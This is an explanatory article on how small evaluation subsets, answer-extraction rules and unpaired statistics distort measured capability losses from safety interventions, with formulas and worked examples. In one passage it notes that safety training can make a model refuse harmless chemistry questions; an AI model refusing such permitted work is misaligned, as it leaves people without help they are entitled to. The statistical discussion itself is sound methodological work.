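# How small evaluation subsets distort measured capability changes and estimates of safety cost

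## What is compared when a safety measure is said to cost capability

Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, often change a finished model to make it safer. They may train it further on examples of refused requests (fine-tuning), push its internal activity in a chosen direction while it runs (steering), or try to remove particular knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous (unlearning). These changes, called *safety interventions*, can also make the model worse at harmless work. To check for this, researchers run a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, on both the original and the changed model and calculate the difference in scores.

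*Utility* means performance on ordinary, harmless tasks, and researchers usually express it as the percentage of benchmark questions answered correctly. The *safety cost*, or *safety tax*, is the utility that the intervention took away:

safety cost = utility before − utility after

If a safety measure lowers a model's utility from 80% to 74%, its safety cost is 6 percentage points. A negative cost is a gain. Researchers can't observe utility directly, so they compare two scores. Each score comes from a limited number of questions, usually in a single run, and depends on the program that marks the answers. The difference between the scores is a *capability swing*, and it can be large even when the model's ability has hardly changed.

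A team with two ways of making a model refuse harmful requests will tend to prefer the one with the smaller drop in capability. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared two sets of safety training data by this measure and concluded that a trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable. The idea has since become a research topic, with a separate heading in the survey *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025). *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for comparing methods of safety fine-tuning, also checks for capability loss with a general knowledge test. For a company deciding whether to ship a safeguard, a ten-point drop is a serious argument against it, while a one-point drop is hardly one. If the ten-point drop is a measurement artefact, users may go without the protection for no reason. Wrongly measuring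 no drop is also harmful, because it hides a real loss.

### One question from start to finish

GSM8K is a widely used set of school word problems. The documentation for EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, gives a sample item on its *GSM8K* page: Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four, and sells the rest for $2 each. How much does she make per day?

The test set has 1,319 questions, and long written answers take computing time, so evaluators often run only a *subset*, which may leave out Janet's question. The sample command in the EvalScope documentation runs only ten questions, with a comment that this limit should be removed for a formal evaluation.

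The toolkit then builds the prompt. By default it puts four solved problems, with the reasoning written out, before Janet's, and ends with an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. This is called a *few-shot chain-of-thought prompt*. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method, using eight solved examples for most of its arithmetic tests, with endings such as "The answer is 11." The examples encourage the model to write out its working, which can greatly affect its success rate. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), a 6-billion-parameter model's success rate fell from 20.6% to 5.2% when it was trained to give only the final answer. The examples also show the model how to format its answer, and the next step depends on that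 format.

Suppose the model writes that 16 − 3 − 4 leaves 9 eggs, and that 9 × 2 makes $18. A short program, the *extraction rule*, then picks the final answer out of this text. *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes two common rules. One accepts only a number that follows the phrase "The answer is", and the other takes the last number in the output. If the model ends with "So she makes $18 a day by selling 9 eggs", the first rule finds no answer, which is a *parse failure*, and the second returns 9, so the model gets no credit under either rule even though it solved the problem.

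When extraction works, the program compares 18 with the stored reference answer and records a 1 for a match or a 0 otherwise. The score is the average of these marks:

score = 100 × (number of questions marked right) / (number of questions asked)

Each question is worth 100/n points, where n is the number of questions asked. The evaluator repeats the procedure with the changed model, ideally with the same questions, solved examples and extraction rule.

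### The benchmarks

Five benchmarks matter most here, and they differ in size by a factor of more than 400.

| Benchmark | Test questions | Form of the answer | Score from blind guessing | Worth of one question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,079 | one of four options | 25% | 0.007 points |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | a number | near 0% | 0.08 points |
| MATH-500 | 500 | a number or expression | near 0% | 0.2 points |
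| GPQA Diamond | 198 | one of four options | 25% | 0.5 points |
| AIME (one year) | 30 | a whole number, 0 to 999 | 0.1% | 3.3 points |

MMLU is the general knowledge test in SafeTuneBed. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the test, with questions drawn from practice exams and similar material in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and at least 100 test questions in each. In the original procedure, the software shows the model up to five solved examples, compares the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D, and takes the highest, so no answer has to be extracted from written text. Evaluators who let the model reason in writing first face the extraction problem again.

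The question about Janet's ducks comes from GSM8K, whose problems take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of the problems contain an error that invalidates the question. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for GSM8K* lists 7,473 training questions and 1,319 test questions.

MATH-500 is a subset of MATH, a collection of 12,500 high-school competition problems introduced in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021). In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) moved 4,500 of the test problems into the training set to provide more training data, and kept 500, chosen at random, for testing. The answers include fractions, roots and symbolic expressions, so a marking program must recognise that ½ and 0.5 are equal. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) describes a typical procedure, in which the program rewrites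 the model's answer and the reference answer in a standard form and compares them as text. If they differ, it tries comparing them as decimal numbers.

GPQA consists of 448 questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from outside the field scored only 34% with more than half an hour of web access per question. The Diamond subset keeps the 198 questions that both expert checkers got right and most non-experts got wrong.

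AIME is an American competition for strong high-school students, held each year in two sessions of 15 problems. *SOD* (2026) notes that exact matching is unambiguous because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. AIME's weakness is that it has only 30 problems a year. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a reasoning model on AIME, GPQA Diamond and MATH-500. Huang and colleagues adopted the same three benchmarks, which have 728 questions in total. In a plain average of the three scores, one AIME problem counts as much as nearly 17 MATH-500 problems.

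### Swings that are hard to believe

A model that has lost all its knowledge of chemistry can still score about 25% on a four-option chemistry test by guessing. A score well below that needs another explanation, and an obvious candidate is unreadable output, which most grading programs mark wrong. A model that guesses on every question but gives unreadable output on 40% of them scores about 15%.

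A score slightly below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions can be due to chance. *Scaling over Scaling* (2025) reports 21.3% on GPQA for a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, and random guessing on 198 questions would score that low about one time in eight. Chance is a poor explanation for the 21.6% that Hendrycks and colleagues recorded for a version of GPT-3 on MMLU's social science subjects, which contain well over a thousand questions. A preference for one letter could explain it, because a model that always picks B scores whatever share of the correct answers are B. Scores on GSM8K and AIME can't be checked this way, because guessing scores almost zero on both.

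A capability gain after safety training is suspect when the training data contained nothing that could improve the capability. Bare refusals contain no arithmetic, so a jump on GSM8K after training on them more likely means that the model now states its answers in a form the extraction rule can match. The case is less clear for SafeChain, a safety dataset with long written reasoning, where a gain on reasoning tests would be surprising but not absurd. Huang and colleagues write that Jiang and colleagues reported better scores on some reasoning tests after training on SafeChain. When Huang and colleagues trained on SafeChain data themselves, all three of their scores fell.

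Scores on related benchmarks should rise or fall roughly together, though not necessarily by the same number of points, since a model has less room to improve on a test it has nearly mastered than on a hard one. Still, it is implausible that a model would lose 15 points on GSM8K's grade-school word problems and none on MATH-500's competition problems because its math ability had declined.

A measured change in capability is clearly suspect if it switches between a loss and a gain when the same stored outputs are rescored. *vSkipper* (2026) contains an example, though the change it tested was made for speed, not safety. A model that had learned to skip some of its layers lost 5.53 points on GSM8K under one rule for extracting answers and gained 5.31 under another. The model's outputs were identical in both cases, so the difference of almost 11 points came entirely from the rules.

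An implausible swing may still be real. A model that has learned to refuse anything mentioning a toxin may decline a good part of the chemistry in GPQA Diamond and finish below chance, and a student who wanted help with those questions has lost something. Unlearning dangerous biology could well damage the biology subjects of MMLU and leave arithmetic alone. Nor does a small amount of training guarantee a small effect. Muennighoff and colleagues trained an existing model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on 1,000 worked examples for 26 minutes, and its AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, with gains on GPQA Diamond and MATH-500 as well. So a strange number is a reason to read the outputs, rescore them and ask more questions before anyone believes it or throws it out. (A believable three-point drop may be just as false. It merely attracts less attention.)

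### Random error and bias

What separates a score from the model's true utility has two parts:

score = true utility + bias + random error

Random error comes from chance in which questions enter the subset and, where the software samples the model's words at random, in which words are drawn. Another draw would give a different error, and over many draws the errors average to zero. Adding questions reduces the part of the error that comes from the choice of questions, but halving its typical size, called the *standard error*, takes four times as many questions.

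How much luck remains also depends on what the score is supposed to describe. A February 2026 report from NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. As Executive Gov summarises the report, the first is performance on a fixed set of questions, and the second is performance on the broader population of similar questions. Asking all 1,319 GSM8K questions removes the luck of question selection from benchmark accuracy. Generalized accuracy is still uncertain, because those questions are only a sample of the word problems that could have been written. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

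Bias shifts scores in a consistent direction, so adding questions does not reduce it. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) acknowledges that its marking rule for MATH misses some mathematically equivalent answers, which lowers scores. Marking can also inflate scores. Wei and colleagues read 50 solutions with the correct answer and found that two had reached it by coincidence. Scores also depend on how evaluators treat unusable outputs. *Auditing the Judge* excluded 1,682 of 63,876 records, including answers cut off before the end, which another evaluator might have marked wrong.

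Such effects may be large, since reported scores differ widely even for an unmodified model. Muennighoff and colleagues list Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct at 84.0% on MATH-500, while Huang and colleagues list it at 65.2%. Both scores are for the same questions, so the choice of questions cannot explain the 19-point gap. The set-ups presumably differed, perhaps in the prompt, the permitted answer length or the marking, but neither paper identifies the cause.

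For a safety cost, what counts is whether the bias is the same before and after:

measured cost = true cost + (bias before − bias after) + (random error before − random error after)

A marking rule that suits one model better than the other distorts the measured difference between them, whereas a broken question that both get wrong does not affect it. For example, an original model and a version changed by a safety intervention might each solve 80% of a benchmark, so the true loss of capability is zero. The extraction rule might miss 2% of the original model's correct answers but 12% of the changed model's, because the intervention changed how the model phrases its conclusions. The expected scores would then be 78.4% and 70.4%, a false loss of 8 points. With 200 questions, the 95% margin on that difference is about 8.5 points either way if the two runs are treated as independent, so zero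 cannot be ruled out. With 1,319 questions, the margin narrows to about 3.3 points, and the false loss appears statistically significant.

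## How far a score moves when only a few questions are asked

The margins of 8.5 and 3.3 points in that last example come from a formula that applies to any benchmark where each answer scores 1 or 0.

### The standard error of one score

Suppose a model would answer a share p of all school word problems correctly. Its mark on a randomly chosen problem is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the average mark is p. The variance, which is the average squared distance from that average, is

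p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

When an evaluator picks n problems independently, the variances of the n marks add up to np(1 − p). Dividing the total of the marks by n to get a score divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of that:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a statistical guide from Anthropic, recommends reporting this figure and the number of questions beside every score.

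If a model's true accuracy is 70%, its score on 100 questions has a standard error of 4.6 points. About 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, so this model will usually score between 61% and 79%.

A capability swing combines the errors of two such scores. If the evaluator draws separate questions for each model, the variances add, and the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of one score. In the table below, both models have a true accuracy of 70%, so every swing is due to sampling error.

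| Questions per model | Standard error of one score | 95% margin on the difference | Chance of a swing of 5 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.5 points | ±18.0 points | 59% |
| 100 | 4.6 | ±12.7 | 49% |
| 200 | 3.2 | ±9.0 | 30% |
| 500 | 2.0 | ±5.7 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | ±4.0 | 2% |
| 14,042 | 0.4 | ±1.1 | practically 0 |

The last row is the full MMLU test set as evaluators usually download it, which is slightly smaller than the 14,079 questions in the original paper. With 100 questions per model, chance alone produces an apparent change of at least 5 points about half the time, and gains and losses are equally likely. The standard error also depends on the score. On 200 questions, it is 3.5 points for a model scoring 50% and 2.1 points for a model scoring 90%.

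### Asking both models the same questions

These margins are too wide if both models answer the same questions. A subset that happens to contain many hard problems lowers both scores, and this effect cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The error calculation accounts for this only if the evaluator makes a *paired comparison*, which means comparing the two models question by question.

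For each question, subtract the original model's mark from the changed model's mark. The result is 0 if both were right or both wrong, −1 if the changed model lost the question, and +1 if it gained it. Questions with a −1 or a +1 are *flips*. If d is the share of questions that flip, the average squared result is d, and the variance is

d − (net change)²

A net change of 4 points is 0.04, and its square is only 0.0016, so for small changes the second term hardly matters. That gives

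standard error of the difference ≈ √(d/n)

On 200 questions, the 95% margin for the difference between two models' scores is about ±4.4 points if 10% of the questions flip (one model answers correctly and the other doesn't) and ±6.2 points if 20% flip, compared with ±9.0 if each model gets separately drawn questions. If two models each scored 70% and their successes were independent, 42% of the questions would flip, which gives the same ±9.0. Fewer questions flip between real models because the same questions tend to be hard for both.

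*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) derives the same expression for models compressed to cut running costs. Such models typically have an accuracy near 50% and flips on about 10% of questions. At those values, an evaluator who ignores the pairing overstates the standard error by a factor of about 2.2 and can mistake a real loss for noise. In the paper's example, a compressed version of Llama-3.1 8B scored 0.79 points lower over several benchmarks. The separate error bars could not show whether the loss was real, but the paired test put the probability of so lopsided a result at under 1 in 50,000 if nothing had changed.

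Their test is easy to do by hand. Suppose that after a safety intervention a model loses 14 of 200 questions and gains 6, a net loss of 4 points. If the intervention had no effect on average, each of the 20 flips would be a coin toss between loss and gain. The probability of 14 or more losses in 20 tosses is 5.8%, just above the conventional 5% threshold. This calculation doesn't use the other 180 questions, whose results didn't change. The √(d/n) formula gives a similar result, with an interval from a loss of 8.4 points to a gain of 0.4.

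Kübler and colleagues suggest removing questions whose answers are unlikely to flip, and they cut one benchmark nearly in half this way while keeping most of its flips. That makes sense for detecting damage, but it is risky for stating a safety cost in points. If half the questions are removed and all the flips remain, a 2-point loss becomes a 4-point loss.

Doing any of this takes more than two published percentages. The evaluator has to save each model's mark on every question and make sure the software draws the same subset both times.

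### How many questions flip in practice

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collects 1,707 published comparisons between an original and a compressed model, all with marks available for individual questions. The median share of questions whose mark flipped was 12% overall, 14% on MMLU, 14.1% on MATH, 7.7% on GSM8K and 4.8% on GPQA. On a 200-question subset, the benchmark medians would give margins of about ±5.2 points for MMLU and MATH, ±3.8 for GSM8K and ±3.0 for GPQA. Individual comparisons varied widely, and the middle half of those on GSM8K ranged from 4% to nearly 20%.

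A score can stay the same even when individual answers flip between right and wrong. In 145 of Singh's comparisons the two scores were exactly equal, and 128 of those still had flips. In the most extreme case, on one MMLU subject with 198 questions, the compressed model got 34 questions newly wrong and 34 others newly right.

Updating a model to a new version also improves its results on some questions and worsens them on others. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) gave 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder relative of MMLU with ten answer options, to Qwen 2.5 and its successor Qwen 3, both with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered every question ten times. The newer model scored 2.8 points higher on average, but while 306 questions improved by more than Cacioli's threshold for measurement error, 254 got worse. The threshold was lenient, since a rise from three correct answers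 in ten to five was enough to pass it, but the median shift among the changed questions was nine answers in ten.

The evidence that the newer Qwen model is better overall is weaker than the evidence for the individual changes. When Cacioli shuffled the version labels at random, at most 299 questions changed in one direction in 95% of the shuffles, so the 306 observed improvements barely exceed the range expected by chance. A small subset would be much less likely to detect the gain. If 28% of questions flip, as here, the margin of error on 200 questions is ±7.3 points, and about one such subset in five would show the newer model scoring lower.

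Cacioli also compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1, a smaller update with an average gain of 1.6 points. In a single run of each model, always using the most probable next word, 329 of 1,997 questions flipped. Repeated answers showed no reliable change for a quarter of those questions, so some flips in a single run come from the models' own inconsistency.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, took the broadest set of measurements, pairing every model with every other model on many benchmarks, more than 100,000 pairs in all. For models of similar accuracy, the results followed a simple rule:

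variance of the paired difference ≈ p(1 − p)

That is the variance of a single model's marks, so a paired difference has roughly the same standard error as one score, and the second column of the table above can serve for both. At 70% accuracy and 200 questions, the margin is about ±6.4 points.

Wang's explanation starts from the fact that questions differ in difficulty. It assumes that each question has its own chance u of a correct answer, the same for both models. If the models answer independently, exactly one of them is right with probability 2u(1 − u). This probability is large for a question that the models get right half the time and close to zero for one that they almost always or almost never solve, as is the case for most questions. Wang models the spread of u as a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p. The average of 2u(1 − u) is then exactly p(1 − p), half the variance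 that two unrelated sets of marks would produce.

On multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, models that score close to guessing flip between right and wrong answers more often than the rule predicts, almost as if their marks were unrelated. This makes the rule unreliable for checking a model that has fallen towards 25% after a safety intervention.

Singh studied compression, Cacioli studied version updates, and Wang mostly compared models from different developers, so none of them measured the flip rate for safety interventions. A light intervention leaves most of the original model unchanged, so it should flip fewer questions than Wang's pairs. For a model at 70%, Wang's 21% seems a cautious planning figure and 10% seems optimistic. An intervention that makes the model refuse some harmless questions or state its answers differently could exceed both figures. After the runs, the evaluator can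 count the flips instead of estimating them.

### Related questions count for less

The formulas so far treat every question as a separate piece of evidence. Many benchmarks contain groups of related questions, or *clusters*, such as several questions about one passage of text. A model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller's remedy is to add a term for the agreement within clusters:

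clustered standard error = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

SE is the ordinary standard error, sᵢ and sⱼ are the marks on two different questions, and s̄ is the average mark. The sum runs over all ordered pairs of questions from the same cluster. If marks within a cluster are unrelated, the products cancel and the ordinary standard error remains. If they are always the same, each cluster counts as a single question.

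On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. It was 1.9 times the ordinary one on MGSM, which has 250 math problems, each in ten languages, and only 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test.

Scores on a small subset can vary much more when many of its questions come from the same template. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small math model on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that makes templates from GSM8K questions and varies their details. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. Ordinary 95% intervals for the 10-template subsets contained the benchmark's overall score only 51% of the time.

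Qiu predicts such losses of precision with the *design effect*, an old formula from survey research:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of questions per cluster, and ρ measures how strongly marks within a cluster agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Dividing n by the design effect gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative. With m = 10 and the ρ of 0.74 that Qiu estimated for the templates, the design effect is 7.7, so those 100 problems gave as much information as about 13 independent ones. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks from 12 software projects, ρ was typically below 0.04, and which projects the tasks came from mattered much less.

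Miller's correction needs a reasonable number of clusters. When Qiu estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole templates from the subset, a method closely related to the clustered standard error, the intervals for the 10-template design still covered the right score only 85% of the time. With 40 programming tasks from two projects, coverage fell to 53%. Ten templates are too few to estimate reliably how much templates differ, and the problem is worse with two projects. Qiu's alternative is to estimate ρ from earlier evaluations and widen the interval accordingly, which brought coverage to 93% or more for ordinary accuracy scores.

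GSM8K and MMLU have no templates, but an evaluator can create clusters by accident. Every MMLU subject has at least 100 test questions, so if the file is sorted by subject, the first 200 questions come from at most two subjects. In a comparable experiment, Qiu drew problems from MATH-500, taking each draw from 12 of the 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. Ordinary intervals contained the correct score 58% of the time. Keeping the mix of subject and difficulty the same in every draw, a form of stratification, raised coverage to 99%.

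For a safety cost, clustering in the flips matters more than clustering in the scores. If a passage is hard for both models, its difficulty cancels in a paired comparison. But an intervention that removes knowledge of biology produces flips concentrated in the biology questions, so the measured cost depends heavily on how many of those the subset contains. For such cases, Miller gives a paired version of the clustered formula that replaces each mark with the difference between the two models' marks.

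### The smallest loss an evaluation will usually find

A margin describes an existing result, but a team also needs to know before running an evaluation whether its subset could reveal the loss it is worried about. The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true change that an evaluation would detect with a set probability, conventionally 80%.

An observed difference counts as statistically significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Observed differences scatter around the true one, so a true loss of exactly 1.96 standard errors would pass the threshold only half the time. To pass it 80% of the time, the true loss has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. For a paired comparison this gives

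minimum detectable effect ≈ 2.80 × √(d/n)

*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) applies the formula to a comparison of two methods for answering questions about videos. One method was right on 18 questions that the other got wrong, and the reverse happened on 17. With 35 such disagreements in 200 questions, the test could reliably detect only differences of 8.3 points or more.

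Solving the formula for n gives the number of questions needed. The last column is for two models that score near 70% and each answer a separately drawn set of questions.

| True loss | Flips on 10% of questions | Flips on 20% of questions | Separate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 310 questions | 630 questions | 1,320 questions per model |
| 3 points | 870 | 1,740 | 3,660 |
| 2 points | 1,960 | 3,920 | 8,240 |
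| 1 point | 7,850 | 15,700 | 33,000 |

The full GSM8K benchmark, with 1,319 questions, is barely large enough to detect a 5-point loss if the evaluator treats the two scores as if they came from separate samples. No benchmark in this comparison is large enough to detect a 1-point loss if 20% of the answers flip between right and wrong.

Miller's version of the formula separates the error that comes from the choice of questions, which Wang calls data noise, from the error that comes from the model's varying answers to the same question, which Wang calls prediction noise. Averaging over several answers per question reduces prediction noise:

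minimum detectable effect = 2.80 × √( (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) / n )

The term ω² is the variance across questions of the difference between model A's and model B's chances of success. The σ² terms are the variance in each model's repeated answers to the same question, averaged over questions. Model A gives K_A answers per question and model B gives K_B.

Miller calculates the minimum detectable effect for a test of 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, assuming that each model's chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between the models. Under these assumptions, it is about 12.9 points with one answer per question and 6.8 with ten. Miller reports 13.2 and 7.5 because of a small error: the calculation uses 1/9 for ω², but the assumptions imply 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12. Even with unlimited answers, the minimum would be 5.7 points, because more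 answers don't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

These numbers are probably too pessimistic for most safety interventions, because the assumptions behind them imply that answers to about 42% of questions flip between right and wrong. If 10% flip, one answer to each of the 198 questions is enough to detect a loss of 6.3 points.

Miller's recommended minimum of 1,000 questions for a new benchmark is too low when models write out one answer per question. It comes from an example in which 969 questions are enough to detect a 3-point difference, but that example assumes no prediction noise, as when software reads the model's probabilities for A, B, C and D directly. With one written answer per question, the same example would need about 3,600 questions.

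Wang's measurements suggest that averaging over answers often pays off, since prediction noise is typically the larger part in paired comparisons. For HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems, Wang estimates how large a difference between two models near 50% must be to reach significance. It is 11 points without pairing or averaging, 8 points with either one, and 2 to 4 points with both. (These are thresholds for an observed difference, so the minimum detectable effects are about 40% larger.)

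Small subsets also exaggerate the losses they detect. Suppose the true loss is 2 points and, on a 200-question subset, 10% of answers flip between right and wrong. The standard error is 2.2 points, so an observed loss must be at least 4.4 points to count as significant. This happens about 14% of the time, and the published safety cost is then more than twice the real one. If ten teams ran this evaluation and published only significant results, the literature would contain one or two papers reporting a large loss and nothing from the other teams.

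### Intervals for very small samples

The factor 1.96 relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent marks follows a bell-shaped normal curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that evaluators should stop relying on it for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated 80,000 sets of marks with known true accuracies and between 3 and 100 questions each. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often.

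The confidence interval can be too narrow partly because the standard error formula uses the observed score in place of the unknown true score p. If a model with a true score of 90% scores 97% by luck, its estimated standard error shrinks, so the interval is too narrow as well as centered too high. If a model solves all 30 AIME problems, its estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. For 27 correct answers out of 30, the interval runs from 79% to an impossible 101%.

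For a single score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of two replacements. The Wilson interval keeps every value of p that is compatible with the observed score, using the standard error that belongs to that p:

|observed score − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The interval runs from 89% to 100% for 30 correct answers out of 30, and from 74% to 97% for 27 out of 30. The other replacement is Bayesian. It treats all accuracies as equally likely beforehand, which gives a beta distribution with parameters 1 + (number right) and 1 + (number wrong). The interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. For 30 out of 30, it is almost the same as the first, at 89% to 99.9%. Both methods take a line or two of code with standard software.

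Comparisons between models are harder. In the paper's simulations of paired tests, every non-Bayesian method tested gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples, and so did the clustered standard error in the simulations with clusters. The paper recommends Bayesian models that represent the pairing or the clusters, and supplies code for both. A simpler fallback is to draw random values from each model's beta distribution and subtract them. This ignores the pairing, so the interval is usually wider than necessary.

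At 100 questions, the usual interval for one score is in effect about 10% too narrow, which matters little for estimating a safety cost when the margin is already ±12.7 points. Bowyer and colleagues say that no fixed test size makes the normal approximation safe, and that their alternatives do no worse on large tests. The problem is greatest for AIME, single MMLU subjects, and paired comparisons with few flips. If none of 50 questions flips, √(d/n) is zero, which seems to prove that the intervention had no safety cost. Yet a model that flips 5% of all questions has about an 8% chance of showing no flips in a sample of 50.

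### The whole benchmark or the wider ability

An evaluator who asks 200 of GSM8K's 1,319 questions may simply want to know what the full run would have shown. The uncertainty is then smaller than the formulas above suggest, because the 200 questions are themselves part of the answer. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026), a paper on shrinking benchmarks, includes the standard adjustment for a random subset of n questions from a benchmark of N. In the notation used here, the adjusted standard error is

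√(p(1 − p)/n) × √((N − n)/(N − 1))

The second factor is the *finite-population correction*. For a model that scores 70% on GSM8K, it reduces the standard error from 3.2 to 3.0 points with 200 questions and from 1.4 to 0.7 with 1,000. With all 1,319 questions, the standard error is zero. The correction hardly affects a 200-question subset of MMLU. It also applies to √(d/n) in a paired comparison.

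*Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (2026) gives a guaranteed margin of error that holds whatever a model's accuracy. With 95% confidence, the score on a random 5,000 MMLU questions, about 36% of the test, is within 1.54 points of the full score. The adjusted formula gives a moderately smaller margin, about 1.0 point, for a model at 70% accuracy. The gap between the two methods is larger for a difference between two models. Paired differences range from −1 to 1, which doubles the guaranteed margin to about 3.1 points, while the adjusted √(d/n) formula gives 0.7 points if 10% of questions flip.

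A claim that a safety intervention made a model worse at mathematics is about generalized accuracy, NIST's term for performance beyond the fixed set of questions, so the finite-population correction does not apply. With flips on 10% of the questions, even the complete GSM8K test leaves a margin of ±1.7 points on the change in generalized accuracy. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which analysed 22 models on benchmarks including GPQA Diamond, notes that two models can differ significantly on the fixed set of questions but not in generalized accuracy.

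Whether a score change describes only the questions asked or similar questions in general affects its margin of error most for AIME, where evaluators normally ask all 30 problems from a year. If a model solves two fewer problems after safety training, its score on that year's competition has fallen by 6.7 points, with no error from the choice of questions. As an estimate of the loss on competition problems in general, that figure has a margin of error of about ±16 points if the model's results changed between right and wrong on 20% of the problems.

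## Why stratified and selected subsets help less than expected

The formulas for sampling error assume that an evaluator draws questions at random. An evaluator can instead take a set number from every school subject, or use earlier models' results to find the questions that best represent the whole benchmark. Both methods can make a single score more accurate without adding questions, but they improve estimates of the difference between two scores much less, and a safety cost is such a difference.

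### What stratifying removes

To draw a *stratified subset* of MMLU, the evaluator sorts the questions into the 57 subjects, decides how many to take from each, and draws that many at random. The overall score is the average of the subject scores, weighted by each subject's share of the full benchmark. If a subject makes up 2% of the benchmark, a subset of 200 drawn in proportion to subject size always contains four questions from it, while a simple random draw can easily contain two or seven.

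Let W_h be the share of questions that belong to subject h, p_h the model's accuracy in that subject, and p its overall accuracy. The variance of a single mark then splits into a part within subjects and a part between them:

p(1 − p) = Σ W_h p_h(1 − p_h) + Σ W_h (p_h − p)²
(total = within subjects + between subjects)

A proportional stratified subset always has the right mix of subjects, so the part between subjects no longer adds to the error:

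standard error (stratified) = √( Σ W_h p_h(1 − p_h) / n )

Suppose a model's subject accuracies are spread evenly from 50% to 90%, with an average of 70%. The total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The variance of an even spread is its width squared divided by 12, so the part between subjects is 0.4²/12 = 0.013, about 6% of the total. With 200 questions, stratifying by subject lowers the standard error from 3.24 to 3.14 points, the same effect as adding 14 random questions.

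Stratifying by subject helps only a little, even though the best and worst subjects are 40 points apart, because a question's subject doesn't predict well whether the model will get it right. To halve the standard error, differences between subjects would have to account for three quarters of the variance, as they would if, for instance, the model scored about 7% in half of the subjects and 93% in the other half.

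Stratifying by difficulty works better than stratifying by subject. *cua-speedrun* (2026) tested ways of choosing 32 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which AI agents operate a computer. Random subsets missed the full score by 5.95 points on average, and random subsets stratified by difficulty missed it by 5.08. The gain could in principle be larger, because grouping questions perfectly by difficulty would remove half the variance of a score under the beta distribution that Wang uses to describe question difficulty.

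A paired comparison already captures this gain, because each question's difficulty largely cancels out. Stratifying by subject then removes only the sampling error that arises when the model changes more in some subjects than in others. If a safety intervention lowers scores by two points in every subject, there is no such error to remove. Stratifying helps little even when the loss is very uneven. Suppose unlearning lowers a model's score by 30 points in subjects that make up 5% of the benchmark and has no effect elsewhere, and 10% of all answers switch between right and wrong. With 200 questions, stratifying lowers the standard error of the measured change from 2.23 to 2.19 points.

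### What Messing's percentages are shares of

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimates how much each part of the evaluation contributes to the uncertainty in an MMLU score. Differences between questions within the same category account for 72.2%, and differences between categories for 7.7%. Another 10.5% arises because some questions suit one model better than another, 6.7% comes from differences between the models, and 2.7% from the wording of the prompt.

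These are shares of the variance of an *estimated average score*, not of individual marks, under a design with 200 questions, four wordings of the prompt, three models, three settings for the randomness of the output, and eight repeats of each combination. The shares depend on the design because averaging shrinks each source of variance by a different factor. The variance between questions is divided by 200, while the variance between repeated answers is divided by the total number of answers, 57,600, and almost disappears. A team that asks each question once, in one wording, would find a larger share for prompts and repeats and a smaller one for questions.

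If stratifying removed the whole 7.7%, the standard error would fall by about 4%, close to the 3% in the worked example. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from differences between questions in the same category, and only adding questions reduces it. Messing also compared ways to use a fixed number of model calls. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of asking new questions first and trying other wordings only after all 200 questions had been used.

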